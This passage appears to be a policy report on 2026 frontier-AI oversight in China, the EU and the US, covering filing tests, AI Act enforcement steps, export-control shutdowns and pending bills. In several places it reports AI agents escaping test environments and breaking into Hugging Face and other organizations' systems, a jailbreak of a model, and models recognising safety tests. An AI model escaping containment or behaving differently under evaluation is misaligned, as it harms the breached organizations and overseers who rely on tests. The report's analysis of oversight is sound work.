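The tests mostly measure control over content. Eight of the 31 risks concern "socialist core values", a heading that covers subversion and separatism as well as pornography and the promotion of terrorism. Nine concern discrimination. Twelve concern commercial wrongs, such as copyright infringement, and violations of other people's rights, such as privacy or reputation. The last two concern inaccurate or useless answers in services that need special care, such as medical advice.

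The list of risks does not mention helping someone make a biological weapon or attack a power grid, or a model escaping its developer's control. Officials could treat instructions for a weapon as "other content prohibited by laws", and a company could add questions about weapons to its question banks. But the standard does not require the company to find out how much the model could actually help an expert or a beginner. Companies must check their models for hidden backdoors and watch for attacks on them. These measures protect the service from outsiders but reveal little about how much harm a user could do with the model.

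The scoring would also work poorly for severe harms. A bank of 2,000 questions needs only 20 on many of the risks. A service could answer all 20 badly and lose just one percentage point, so it could still be far above the 90 percent mark. That may be tolerable for unfair competition, where a court can award damages later. For a weapon that could kill thousands of people, a regulator would want a separate limit that good answers on other subjects could not offset.

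The scope of the measures creates a similar problem. A weak chatbot needs clearance if it could influence public opinion, but a far more capable model doesn't if its developer uses it only in-house. That makes sense for controlling what the public reads, but not for preventing theft of the model or an accident during its development.

Some of the people involved want tests for severe harm as well. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026), a report for the World Internet Conference, calls for tests of dangerous capabilities before deployment where the harm could be widespread and hard to reverse. It also calls for developers to set the limits in advance and keep a way to shut the system down. Several contributors to the report, including Zhang Linghan of the China University of Political Science and Law, had also helped draft the filing standard.

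China's other new rules in 2026 address different problems. Rules on AI companions, in force since 15 July, forbid companies from designing them to replace real relationships or make users dependent. The Ministry of Commerce separately registers exports of AI technology. Lianhe Zaobao's *中国官媒：DeepSeek和MiniMax完成AI模型出海登记* reports that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed this registration to release models openly and license them abroad. On 31 July, the government's planning agency promised to speed up work on a national AI law, which could add tests for severe harm.

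## The European Union's AI Act: negotiation written into enforcement

The EU's AI Act lets a company release a general-purpose model, the kind behind services such as ChatGPT, without asking permission, so EU officials cannot keep a chatbot off the market by leaving its paperwork pending, as Chinese officials can. After the release, the European Commission, the EU's executive, can investigate the model, demand changes, restrict its sale or fine the company. The Commission's AI Office does most of this work, and it may talk to the company before each main step except a fine.

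Companies' duties began on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could enforce them only from 2 August 2026. PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers* reports that the Commission must wait until August 2027 for models already on the market when the duties began. All developers must document their models and publish a summary of their training data. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports that developers of the most advanced models, which the Act calls models "with systemic risk", must also address dangers such as biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. China's filing tests largely don't cover these dangers.

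A developer must tell the Commission when it knows it is building one of these advanced models. The Commission should therefore hear about a powerful model before release, but it has no approval to withhold. (The assessments that the Act requires for high-risk AI systems now start in December 2027 at the earliest.)

### From a question to a fine

*Article 91* of the Act, in the European Commission's online edition, lets the Commission request the records a company has to keep and any other information needed to check compliance. The Commission must set a deadline in the request and warn of fines for misleading answers. Before the Commission sends a request, the AI Office may start a "structured dialogue" with the company. The articles that mention this dialogue set no format or time limit for it.

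Article 92 allows the AI Office to test a model if a company's answers are not enough to judge compliance, or if the Office wants to investigate a systemic risk. The Office must first consult the AI Board, which represents the member states, and may discuss the company's own tests and safeguards with the company. The Commission can appoint outside experts to do the testing. It can demand the model's weights (the numbers a model learns in training), its source code and any access the company's own employees have. It can also make the company switch off any logs of what the evaluators do, which should make it harder for the company to learn the test questions and prepare its next model for them.

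Article 93 lets the Commission request three kinds of measure. It can ask a company to meet its basic duties, such as documentation. It can ask the company to take steps to reduce a systemic risk, but only after an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern". It can also ask the company to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. This last request is the most severe, yet the article requires only that the measure be "necessary and appropriate" and does not require an evaluation first. A court would probably still expect strong evidence.

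The AI Office may hold another dialogue before the Commission requests a measure. If the provider of a systemic-risk model offers commitments during those talks, the Commission can make them binding and declare that it has no further grounds for action.

*Article 94* of the AI Act, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, gives companies the procedural rights in a 2019 EU law on product checks. That law normally requires an authority to give a company at least 10 working days to respond before the authority acts. In an emergency, the authority can act first and hear the company as soon as possible afterwards.

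Fines come last, and *Article 101* caps them at 3 percent of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so the percentage sets the limit for any company with turnover above €500 million. To impose a fine, the Commission must find that the company intentionally or negligently broke the Act, failed to answer a request for information properly, ignored a requested measure or withheld access to its model. The Commission has to make the case for a fine, whereas pesticide makers have to defend their products' safety at a cancellation hearing. The model can normally stay on sale in the meantime.

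### Fifty pages and 21 days

Before the European Commission fines a company, it must send the company its preliminary findings and allow a response. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out the procedure. These rules took effect on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

The company answers in writing, in no more than 50 pages plus supporting evidence. The rules do not provide for an oral hearing or for cross-examining the Commission's experts. A company accused of breaking EU competition law, by contrast, can ask for an oral hearing.

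The company can see the Commission's file only after it receives the findings. It gets every document that the findings mention, with business secrets removed. Its outside lawyers and technical experts can normally read the whole file unredacted, except for the Commission's internal papers, but they can't share it with the company. If the case relies on a rival's confidential test results, the company engineers who know the model best may never see those results in full.

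| Step | Time allowed |
|---|---|
| Structured dialogue | No limit |
| Answering an information request or giving access to a model | Set by the Commission each time |
| Responding before the Commission requests a measure | Normally at least 10 working days |
| Responding to preliminary findings | At least 21 days |
| Outside advisers' requests to share more of the file | 7 days after they get access |
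| Objecting to the release of confidential information | 7 days |
| Imposing a fine | 5 years after the conduct ends, or up to 10 if the Commission keeps investigating |

The last period can run longer if a case goes to court. Apart from that limit, the Commission has no deadline for finishing a case. A developer may well have replaced the disputed model by the time a case ends, although the Commission could still fine the developer for what it did.

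In urgent cases, the Commission can also order interim measures before it opens proceedings, if it sees a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects. These measures can include stopping a company from putting a model on the market. The Commission needs only a prima facie finding, meaning that the company appears to have broken the Act. The rules set no end date for such an order and no fixed deadline for hearing the company afterwards, whereas California's old rules entitled a robotaxi company to a hearing within 21 days of requesting one.

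In an emergency, the Commission could have something like a veto over one model. But this power appears in the implementing regulation, not in the Act's articles on enforcement. Article 93 lets the Commission "request" measures, and Article 101 requires it to write "detailed arrangements and procedural safeguards" for fines. A company whose release the Commission blocked could argue that neither article authorizes such orders.

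### What makes a commitment binding

A binding commitment under the AI Act is a formal decision, so a company can't simply back out of it, whereas EPA had no way to enforce AMVAC's promise to stop selling the weedkiller DCPA. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* compares these commitments to a procedure in EU competition law, in which companies offer to change their behaviour and the Commission can make the offer binding.

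Microsoft's case shows that such a decision can have considerable force without ensuring compliance. In 2009 the company settled a competition case by promising to show Windows users in Europe a screen offering a choice of web browsers. It then left the screen out of an update to Windows 7 for about 14 months, and some 15 million users never saw it. In 2013 the Commission fined Microsoft €561 million for breaking the promise. The Commission did not have to prove its original case, because breaking a binding commitment is itself an offence under competition law.

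The AI Act is less clear about the penalty for breaking a commitment, which is not one of the four grounds for a fine in Article 101. Under the implementing regulation, the Commission may reopen a closed case if a company breaks its commitments, if the company gave misleading information, or if the risks from the model change significantly. The Commission might then have to prove the original infringement with evidence that is years old. It could argue instead that a broken commitment is itself a breach of the Act, but the wording of Article 101 leaves that open to dispute. Article 101 does require the Commission to take commitments into account when it sets a fine, including those in the voluntary code of practice that most of the relevant developers have signed.

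Competition law is also more open. The Commission must publish a summary of the proposed commitments, give outsiders at least a month to comment and publish its final decision. Hornstein wanted EPA to handle its label negotiations in much the same way. Neither Article 93 nor the implementing regulation requires any of this. If a case began with a complaint from a company that builds products on the model, that company can comment before the Commission closes the case. Other outsiders, such as safety researchers or the victims of an incident, have no such right under these rules. The Commission could still choose to publish commitments, and it would have good reason to, since rivals and researchers may notice a broken promise before officials do.

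The courts offer outsiders some protection. A company can challenge a Commission decision addressed to it, and others can challenge the decision if it concerns them directly and individually. In 2020 the EU's highest court annulled a decision that had made commitments by the film studio Paramount binding. The French broadcaster Canal+ had objected that the commitments undermined its own contract with Paramount, and the court held that the Commission had not respected Canal+'s rights. The mirex users in the United States challenged EPA's settlement and failed. But Canal+ had a contract to defend, and a member of the public worried about an AI model probably could not show direct and individual concern. The court has wider power over fines, which it can cancel, reduce or increase.

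A case under the Digital Services Act, an EU law on online platforms, was resolved faster than Microsoft's. In April 2024 the Commission opened a case about a TikTok app that rewarded users for watching videos. It feared the rewards programme could be addictive, especially for children, and threatened to suspend it. TikTok halted the programme within days. It then committed to withdraw the programme from the EU permanently, and the Commission made that commitment binding in August, 105 days after the case began. The threat of suspension probably mattered more than the commitments procedure, much as EPA's emergency order did with DCPA. TikTok also gave up only an optional feature, which is much easier than withdrawing a company's main model.

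These prominent cases suggest that a binding commitment works best when the regulator can easily check the result. Anyone can see whether an app still pays rewards, but outsiders would struggle to tell whether an AI company had kept a promise to improve its internal security. The cases do not show how often commitments replace contested decisions, or how often companies keep them.

### Talks first, then questions

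The AI Office spent the year before August 2026 in informal talks with developers about how they assessed and reduced risks. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* calls these talks "a first tool of choice" and says the office would continue or even intensify them once it had formal powers, which it might use where talks were "not sufficient". Limited staff may be one reason for this preference. The office had 140 staff in the months before enforcement began, and 40 of them worked on AI safety, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*.

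The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August, but Borak (2026) had already reported the requests on 26 August in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*. In one set, the office asked leading developers about security, outside testing and how they monitored models after release. It sent another set to more than 30 companies that had not published proper summaries of their training data or joined the informal talks.

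Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for the Act, reportedly said that some developers did not receive a request because the Commission had already been in close dialogue with them (Nemko Digital, *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests*, 2026). Companies therefore have a reason to cooperate early, and the AI Office can save its formal requests for those that don't. But Article 101 mentions misleading information alongside formal requests, so it may not allow fines for false statements made in informal talks. The dispute over what Cruise told California officials about its crash shows why that could matter.

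Several incidents that summer strained the talks. During a test in July, OpenAI's AI agents escaped their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. Anthropic then disclosed that its models had broken into three organizations' systems during tests. According to *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026), a Commission spokesman said in September that the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall models "in extreme cases".

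On 6 November the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about how many incidents had happened, which models were involved and whether any had occurred in Europe. According to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), Virkkunen said the companies had reported incidents as the Act requires, but the Commission still lacked a full picture and had learned of some incidents from the press. She added that the companies did not always know what their agents were doing. Dialogue can't uncover information the companies lack, so the Commission may have to use its evaluation powers or require better monitoring.

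The companies replied on 24 November, according to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages*. In early December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported, citing unnamed sources, that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. The Commission confirmed only that it had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies.

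Any case would face a legal problem because the Act exempts some research done before a model goes on sale, and the incidents happened during testing. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers dispute how far the Act reaches. Bloomberg's sources suggested that the Commission could treat the incidents as a failure to assess risks during internal research. KultureGeek points out that developers of systemic-risk models must also address risks that arise while they develop a model. If the Commission doubts that it would win that argument, it should find commitments from the companies more attractive, but they may offer less.

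The Commission faces political pressure from both sides. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that President Trump has accused the EU of using its technology laws against American companies, while civil society groups have urged EU leaders to back full enforcement. The Commission had not fined either company by early December, but this is weak evidence of leniency because it had held its powers for only four months and had received the latest replies less than two weeks earlier. Even the TikTok case took more than three months from its opening, though the company gave way almost at once.

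## United States review of frontier models in 2026

The US government reviews advanced AI models under an executive order that President Trump issued on 2 June 2026, rather than under a law like the AI Act. The order describes the review as voluntary. On 12 June, a government letter led Anthropic to withdraw two models from all its customers. By the end of June, OpenAI had also held back a new model because officials asked it to.

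### An order that disclaimed licensing

The review grew out of a worry about hacking. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), an article from the Center for American Progress, a progressive think tank, reports that in April 2026 Anthropic announced a model called Mythos with very strong cybersecurity abilities. Trump was due to sign an order in response on 21 May but rejected the draft hours beforehand. *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR, reports that his former AI adviser David Sacks had raised concerns. On 2 June Trump signed a milder version, Executive Order 14409.

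The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) directs agencies to build a classified test of how well AI models can hack. The director of the National Security Agency then decides which models count as "covered frontier models". A developer can ask whether its unfinished model is covered. If it is, the developer can give officials access for up to 30 days and help them choose "trusted partners" that will get the model early, such as companies that run critical infrastructure.

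Those 30 days come before the release to trusted partners. The order sets no limit on how long the public may then have to wait for the model, though some accounts, including JURIST's *Trump signs executive order calling for government access to frontier AI models*, describe the period as the 30 days before public release.

The order says its section on frontier models does not authorize any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". It also says it creates no rights anyone can enforce against the government. Developers therefore have written assurance that the review is not a licence, but they can't enforce the order in court if officials start to treat the review as one.

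The president may have given up little by including the disclaimer. Just Security argues that he could not lawfully have created a licensing system without authority from an existing or new statute, and that the courts would have blocked any attempt. In July, the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) listed ways a voluntary system could fall short: major developers might stay out, the criteria might cover too few models, or the reviews might be too short to find the dangers. But by then the government had shown it had another way to stop a release.

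### How an export control became a shutdown

On 12 June the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter telling the company to deny Mythos 5 and Fable 5 to foreign nationals, including those living in the United States without permanent residence. The Brennan Center (2026) describes Fable 5 as the publicly accessible version of Mythos 5. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that the department used an "is informed" requirement, which lets it tell one company in confidence that it now needs a licence for a particular export. The letter came without warning, and the public could not read it until Bloomberg published it four days later.

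The order allowed American citizens to keep using both models. But the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, reports that Anthropic found the restriction so complex to enforce that it felt it had to shut the models down. A company that sells access online may know a customer's email address and payment card but not their citizenship, and a business customer may have staff from dozens of countries. The order therefore worked like an interim suspension for all users.

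The legal basis was doubtful. Under the export rules, showing controlled "technology" or source code to a foreigner inside the United States can count as exporting it. But Fable's users receive answers and never see the model's code or weights, and the Commerce Department said in 2016 that potential access to technology does not amount to receiving it. The department could reply that a rival can copy much of a model's ability by asking it a huge number of questions and training another model on the answers, which Anthropic has accused foreign laboratories of doing. That would probably not be enough, according to the Harvard Law Review essay, because the rules don't treat a compiled program as source code even though a skilled engineer can, with much work, reconstruct source code from it.

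The letter also cited a rule about military-intelligence users in certain countries, such as Russia and China. But the letter covered foreigners from every country, and it did not say what military use of the models the department feared.

The company Legion Legaltech sued the government on 23 June. The shutdown lasted nineteen days, according to *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026), so it ended around 1 July. That gave a court only about a week to rule on the order while the models were off.

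Anthropic said it had already tested Fable with officials and received assurances that it was safe. According to the Cato Institute, another private organization had reported a jailbreak, a way of getting past the model's safeguards. After the letter, the government justified its decision with verbal evidence, and nobody has reported an expert evaluation that supported it. Anthropic got the controls lifted through private talks, and Fable returned with new safeguards that limited what it could do and passed more requests to weaker models.

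### OpenAI's limited preview

OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 on 26 June, while Anthropic's models were still offline. It gave the model only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. In a statement quoted by the Center for American Progress, OpenAI said the government had requested this. Sam Altman, its chief executive, called the limited release "bad news" and said the company had been planning an open launch. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) says the administration pressured OpenAI and that the government had vetted the partners. De Mooy puts the number of partners at roughly 100 and notes that nobody published the criteria for choosing them. On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI "the green light" for a broad launch.

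A calculation with partly invented numbers shows how Anthropic's experience could have changed OpenAI's answer. Suppose agreeing to a limited preview means losing 14 days of sales, while refusing might lead to a 19-day shutdown. A developer that wants only to minimize lost days should agree only if it thinks the chance of a shutdown after refusing is more than 74 percent.

But a shutdown also breaks products customers have built on the model, and some of those customers may leave for a rival. If a day of shutdown does three times as much damage as a day of delay, the developer should agree once the chance of a shutdown passes about 25 percent. In May, a developer might have put that chance at 1 or 2 percent, since the industry had no reason to expect export controls. After seeing a competitor's model shut down for two weeks, it could easily guess 30 percent, even if no official had mentioned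 the possibility.

Administrative lawyers use the term "agency threat" for a warning that gets a firm to change its conduct without an order or a rule. The Center for American Progress calls the action against Anthropic an "implicit threat" to every later model and is certain that OpenAI took note. De Mooy says more cautiously that developers were "likely calculating" that resisting would be worse for them than complying. Nobody has published an explicit warning to OpenAI, and the company had other reasons to agree. It was already in regular contact with officials, it had a contract to provide AI for the Defense Department's classified systems, and officials may have told it about a danger it took seriously.

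| Link in the sequence | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Commerce told Anthropic to bar foreign nationals | Documented in the published letter |
| Anthropic shut the models down for everyone because it could not enforce a partial ban | Anthropic's own explanation |
| The new safeguards persuaded officials to lift the controls | Inferred, because the talks were private |
| OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 because officials asked | Documented in statements by OpenAI and Altman |
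| OpenAI agreed because of what happened to Anthropic | Inferred, mainly from the timing |
| OpenAI waited for clearance before the broad launch | Altman's statement and the Axios report |

The Cato Institute concludes that companies that refuse the tests will probably face retaliation. But if Anthropic's account is right, and it tested Fable with officials and still lost access to its customers, then taking part in the tests was not enough to protect it. A cautious competitor would want clear approval before a broad launch, which is close to what OpenAI waited for.

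The Commerce Department's bargaining position was the opposite of EPA's in the pesticide cases. It needed only to send a letter, so it could get concessions without spending much or proving its case.

### The framework completed in August

On 3 August the White House said it had finished the voluntary framework by the order's deadline. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, but that the White House would not disclose the final version's contents. The next day, officials went through the document with invited companies. They let no one scan or photograph it, so the companies have had to rely on memory, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), a September report on gaps in the framework. Most of what outsiders know comes from unnamed people briefed on such meetings.

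Those people said the framework covers closed models, whose developers keep the weights private, if the models have state-of-the-art abilities and pose a risk to national security. The framework defines neither condition clearly. One of them told Axios that companies are in effect supposed to know when they are making a frontier model. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported on the day of the meeting that open models are exempt. This exemption is an odd gap in a pre-release review, because a developer can switch off a closed model later, as Anthropic did, but can't recall weights that people have already downloaded.

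Less is known about the tests. The order calls for a classified benchmark of models' hacking ability, though the framework's reference to national security might allow officials to consider other dangers, such as biological weapons. Several agencies take part, and no single office is in charge. The government must store the models securely and keep detailed logs of who uses them. Officials encouraged companies to submit versions as close to release as possible. Testers would then examine nearly the same model the public will get, but the company would have little time to fix a serious problem without delaying its launch.

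The review can take up to 30 days. De Mooy, writing just after officials finished the framework, points out that nobody had defined when the 30 days start, what justifies an extension or what happens when they end. Officials had already seen GPT-5.6's capabilities when OpenAI gave the model to trusted partners, and the broad launch then waited about two more weeks. This later wait had no limit, because the order's 30 days run only until partners get the model.

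Reports on the framework mention no way to appeal, and the order gives developers no enforceable rights. A developer that disagrees with a request can keep talking to officials, or launch anyway and risk a letter like the one Anthropic received.

Both companies and campaigners complained about the secrecy. Semafor reported that firms outside the briefings might not volunteer for the review because they didn't know enough about it. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a nonprofit that wants stricter rules, argued that a rulebook for protecting the public could not work if only technology companies knew what was in it (Fortune, 2026). Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology (Fortune, 2026). A White House official told Axios that the government did not have to "broadcast" even unclassified material to everyone.

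The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026), and in mid-October, according to Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*. (Adam Conner also wrote the Center for American Progress article.)

### The September accord and its deadlines

In the autumn the administration relied more on companies to check themselves. On 29 September Trump and six companies signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to a summary by the law firm Crowell & Moring, *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), the companies agreed to monitor their models during training and use for dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and to prevent the models from accessing systems they should not reach. Each company would also have an internal team to check those controls and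 would undergo outside audits. Trump described the arrangement as "self-policing". *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president, at the announcement, praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

On 4 October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy, chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Its charter, adopted on 15 October, gave it 120 days, until 12 February 2027, to settle how the government should handle the technology. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, reports that members discussed no new laws or rules at the first official meeting. But the task force planned a system for laboratories to give the government early warning of breaches and jailbreaks, and its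 leaders said they would not tolerate late notification. Daws (2026), in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force*, reports that Clayton may also let the industry set up its own body to write safety and security standards.

The task force met the companies again on 3 December and agreed the first dates. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) gives them as follows:

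| Date | What the companies agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a process for internal controls, including controls that keep models out of systems in unexpected ways |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls in place |
| 31 January 2027 | Aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance |

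Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes Semafor's description of the accord as "nonbinding", and the last item in the table is only an aim. Officials also told companies that the June review was voluntary, then used a separate law against one of them. A company that misses a date in December might reasonably wonder whether officials would do so again.

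The accord covers how a company monitors its own models, while the framework covers what officials see before a launch, so the accord does not obviously replace the earlier review. A developer could meet every deadline in the table and still receive a request to delay its next model.

### Voluntary, licensed or something worse

Executive Order 14409 does not require developers to submit models, so the government's description of the review as voluntary is accurate as far as the order goes. A June White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), presents the order as a way to strengthen cybersecurity and protect critical infrastructure. The letter to Anthropic was compulsory, but it relied on export law, not the order. The review can therefore be voluntary in law even if a sensible company would hesitate to refuse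 it.

The Center for American Progress calls the combined effect de facto licensing, because the administration now influences what standards a model must meet, who gets it early and when everyone else can have it. It mainly fears political abuse. The Defense Department had been in a legal fight with Anthropic since February, and the administration wanted to label the company a "supply chain risk". The Center's article does not prove that this fight led to the export letter, but outsiders can't rule it out because the government gave no detailed public reasons for the letter.

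The Cato Institute calls the secret review worse than a formal licence. It doesn't want an FDA for AI, but it says a regulator like the FDA must at least base decisions on specific risks, answer to Congress and give companies some due process. The review offers little of this, and Cato thinks the informality makes decisions almost impossible to trace or dispute.

Whether informal review is worse for a developer than formal procedure depends on whether the developer is more worried about delay or unpredictability. Anthropic lost nineteen days and OpenAI about two weeks, while a formal procedure can delay a product for years, as it did with aspartame. But a company can plan for a long review if it knows the tests and the timetable, which it can't do for a letter that arrives without warning. Cato also says that the FDA can impose extra reviews for political reasons, which suggests that formal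 procedure would still leave a risk of favouritism, though it would leave more evidence of it.

The American system only partly fits Carpenter and Ezell's definition of an approval regime. Officials have had something close to a veto over at least GPT-5.6, but no public evidence shows which test results led them to hold that model back or allow its release. In China, companies can read the pass marks before they apply.

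### The case for informality

Between 12 June and 8 July, officials restricted Anthropic's models, agreed terms for their return, asked OpenAI to limit its launch and then cleared a broad launch. They could hardly have acted this fast through formal procedure. Even the FTC's quick notice-and-comment rules took far longer on average. If a model could help criminals break into hospitals or power companies, a month of public argument might be too long.

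Some of the evidence is also dangerous to publish. A detailed account of how someone got past Fable's safeguards would show other people how to do it. If officials released the questions in their hacking test, developers could train models to give harmless answers to those questions without making the models safer. A formal hearing involves exchanging documents and keeping a written record, so it would need special arrangements to prevent both problems.

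In June the government had no suitable statute, so an official who believed Fable was dangerous had to stretch an old law, ask the company for help or wait for Congress. De Mooy, a critic, accepts that reviewing these models before release is reasonable in principle, because governments have long done the same for other technologies with both civilian and military uses. The Center for American Progress, also critical, concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done something similar.

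However, these arguments justify less secrecy than the government has kept. De Mooy points out that export rules have long stated publicly the thresholds that bring a product under control, such as the bit length of encryption, while the methods for assessing it stayed classified. Officials could do the same here, and could also publish how long a review lasts and how to challenge it without helping hackers. They can also act quickly and hold a hearing later, as California's rules on robotaxi permits show.

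The lack of a statute also makes the arrangement fragile. If a court ruled that using a chatbot is not an export, the government would lose its most effective means of pressure, and developers might become less willing to grant its requests. Congress could avoid this by giving the government a temporary power to restrict a model, subject to review by a judge. Several bills would replace the current system with a statutory one.

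### Whether anyone was safer

Fable returned after the shutdown with new safeguards, and users could see it pass more of their requests to weaker models. These changes are the clearest sign that the review reduced a danger, but they mostly show that Fable had become less useful for some tasks. Testing whether it had also become harder to misuse would require trying the reported jailbreak, and similar attacks, on the versions from before and after the shutdown. Anthropic and the government may have done this in private, but no published result lets outsiders check.

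The shutdown also harmed security. The order directs officials to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get advanced models to defend themselves. Any of these institutions that relied on Fable lost access for nineteen days, as did the people the government was worried about. De Mooy notes that customers learned without warning that the government could shut off an important supplier, with no published conditions for restoring access.

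The delay to GPT-5.6 is harder to judge. OpenAI and Altman described limits on who could use the model but no change to the model itself. The order intends the extra time to let trusted partners find and repair weaknesses in their own systems before attackers get the same tool. The partners may have done so, and two weeks could be enough to fix an urgent flaw. But nobody has reported how many flaws they found, and the partners, about 100 organizations, are a small share of those a criminal could attack.

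Outsiders also lost a source of information that summer. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government body that tests models, had been publishing reports on its assessments. According to De Mooy, days after Trump signed the order, the administration reportedly told the center to stop publishing them. She thinks the public could at least get yearly figures on how many models officials reviewed, how long the reviews took and what officials decided.

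The review also took place when models were nearly finished, which was too late to prevent some of the most serious incidents that followed. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test, before the model involved had gone through an ordinary public release. Axios reported that even the framework completed the following month had no process for companies to report such incidents publicly.

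Later measures deal with this problem more directly. In the autumn, three federal agencies published ten voluntary practices for handling incidents during training and testing. The practices, summarized in ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*, advise developers to watch for unexpected activity, shut it down, notify the government and make sure the agents are contained before resuming work. The accord's internal controls have a similar purpose. If companies carry out these steps, they could do more to prevent another incident like the one at Hugging Face than a month's delay before a launch.

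It will be hard to tell whether they do. The December deadlines cover hiring an auditor but set no date for publishing the findings. The reporting system the task force is building would send warnings to the government, which has so far not disclosed most of what it knows about these models.

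## Design choices and current bills for frontier AI approval

Approval works for drugs partly because a regulator knows what the product is, can see who is developing it and can measure most of its dangers. Carpenter and Ezell doubt that frontier AI meets these conditions, though they think better tests and experience with other kinds of regulation could make approval more suitable. In 2026 officials could tell which companies were building the leading models, but they had more trouble defining the product and the most trouble measuring its dangers.

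That may be one reason most of the bills before Congress would not create a full approval regime. They would let officials stop a dangerous model, but a developer could usually release a model without waiting for permission.

### A product that keeps changing

A drug stays the same molecule however many people take it, so regulators can combine evidence from thousands of patients. But a developer may update an AI model every few weeks, and customers can train it further or connect it to new tools. Carpenter and Ezell note that such changes can alter the risks, so evidence about one version may not apply to the next.

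The most detailed attempt at a definition is in the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill introduced in July by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. It covers models that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train, counting any later training by the developer. The Commerce Department would have 180 days to write rules on which later changes are large enough to require a new risk assessment.

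Developers can count operations in advance, so they would know whether the law applied to them. But De Mooy warns that more efficient methods can produce the same abilities with less computing, and that a little extra training can add new ones. She would use computing power only to screen for models that need a closer look. The bill would let Commerce raise the limit but not lower it. If a developer trained a dangerous model with half as much computing as the limit, officials would have to ask Congress to change the law.

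Development is easier to observe because, as Carpenter and Ezell point out, training a leading model takes so much computing power that the companies supplying it could detect the work. Unlike a drug shelved after failed trials, an unreleased model can still do damage. OpenAI's agents were running on an unreleased model when they broke into Hugging Face, so a regime that began at release would have started too late. The FRONTIER Act's emergency powers also cover development and internal use.

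### Tests that a model may recognise

Scientists know that many drugs can damage the liver, and they have established ways to measure the damage. Carpenter and Ezell doubt that anyone can put reliable probabilities on the dangers of a frontier model, some of which have never happened. Testers also tend to look for dangers they have already imagined. Before 2008, for instance, regulators tested whether banks could withstand a crisis but did not imagine a severe enough fall in house prices.

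Carpenter and Ezell warned in 2024 that training might teach AI models to behave well in tests and differently in use, a problem regulators did not face with the rats in the aspartame studies. In 2025, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 sometimes said during safety tests that it suspected it was being tested. This makes good test results harder to trust, though it doesn't prove that the model would have behaved worse outside the tests.

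Tests can also become less useful as models improve. Once nearly every new model gets top marks on a test of hacking skill, a regulator can no longer use it to identify the most dangerous models. The FRONTIER Act would require the largest developers to hire private evaluators licensed by the Commerce Department. Commerce would have to revoke an evaluator's licence if new technology made the evaluator's methods obsolete.

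A failed safety test is usually better evidence than a passed one. If a model helps a tester take over a copy of a hospital's network, it has that ability. If it doesn't, it may lack the ability, it may have held back, or the tester may have prompted it poorly. Officials can therefore justify stopping a model more easily than certifying one as safe.

### Who could stop a model

Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". That means a present or impending risk that the model will contribute to a single incident with more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. The risk must arise in certain ways, such as through help with a weapon, a cyberattack without human oversight, or a model escaping its developer's control.

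According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), no federal official could restrict a model on these grounds in any other way. That would bar officials from trying to prevent an imminent catastrophe with another export letter like the one Anthropic received in June. They might still send one for a different reason, such as keeping the technology from a foreign army.

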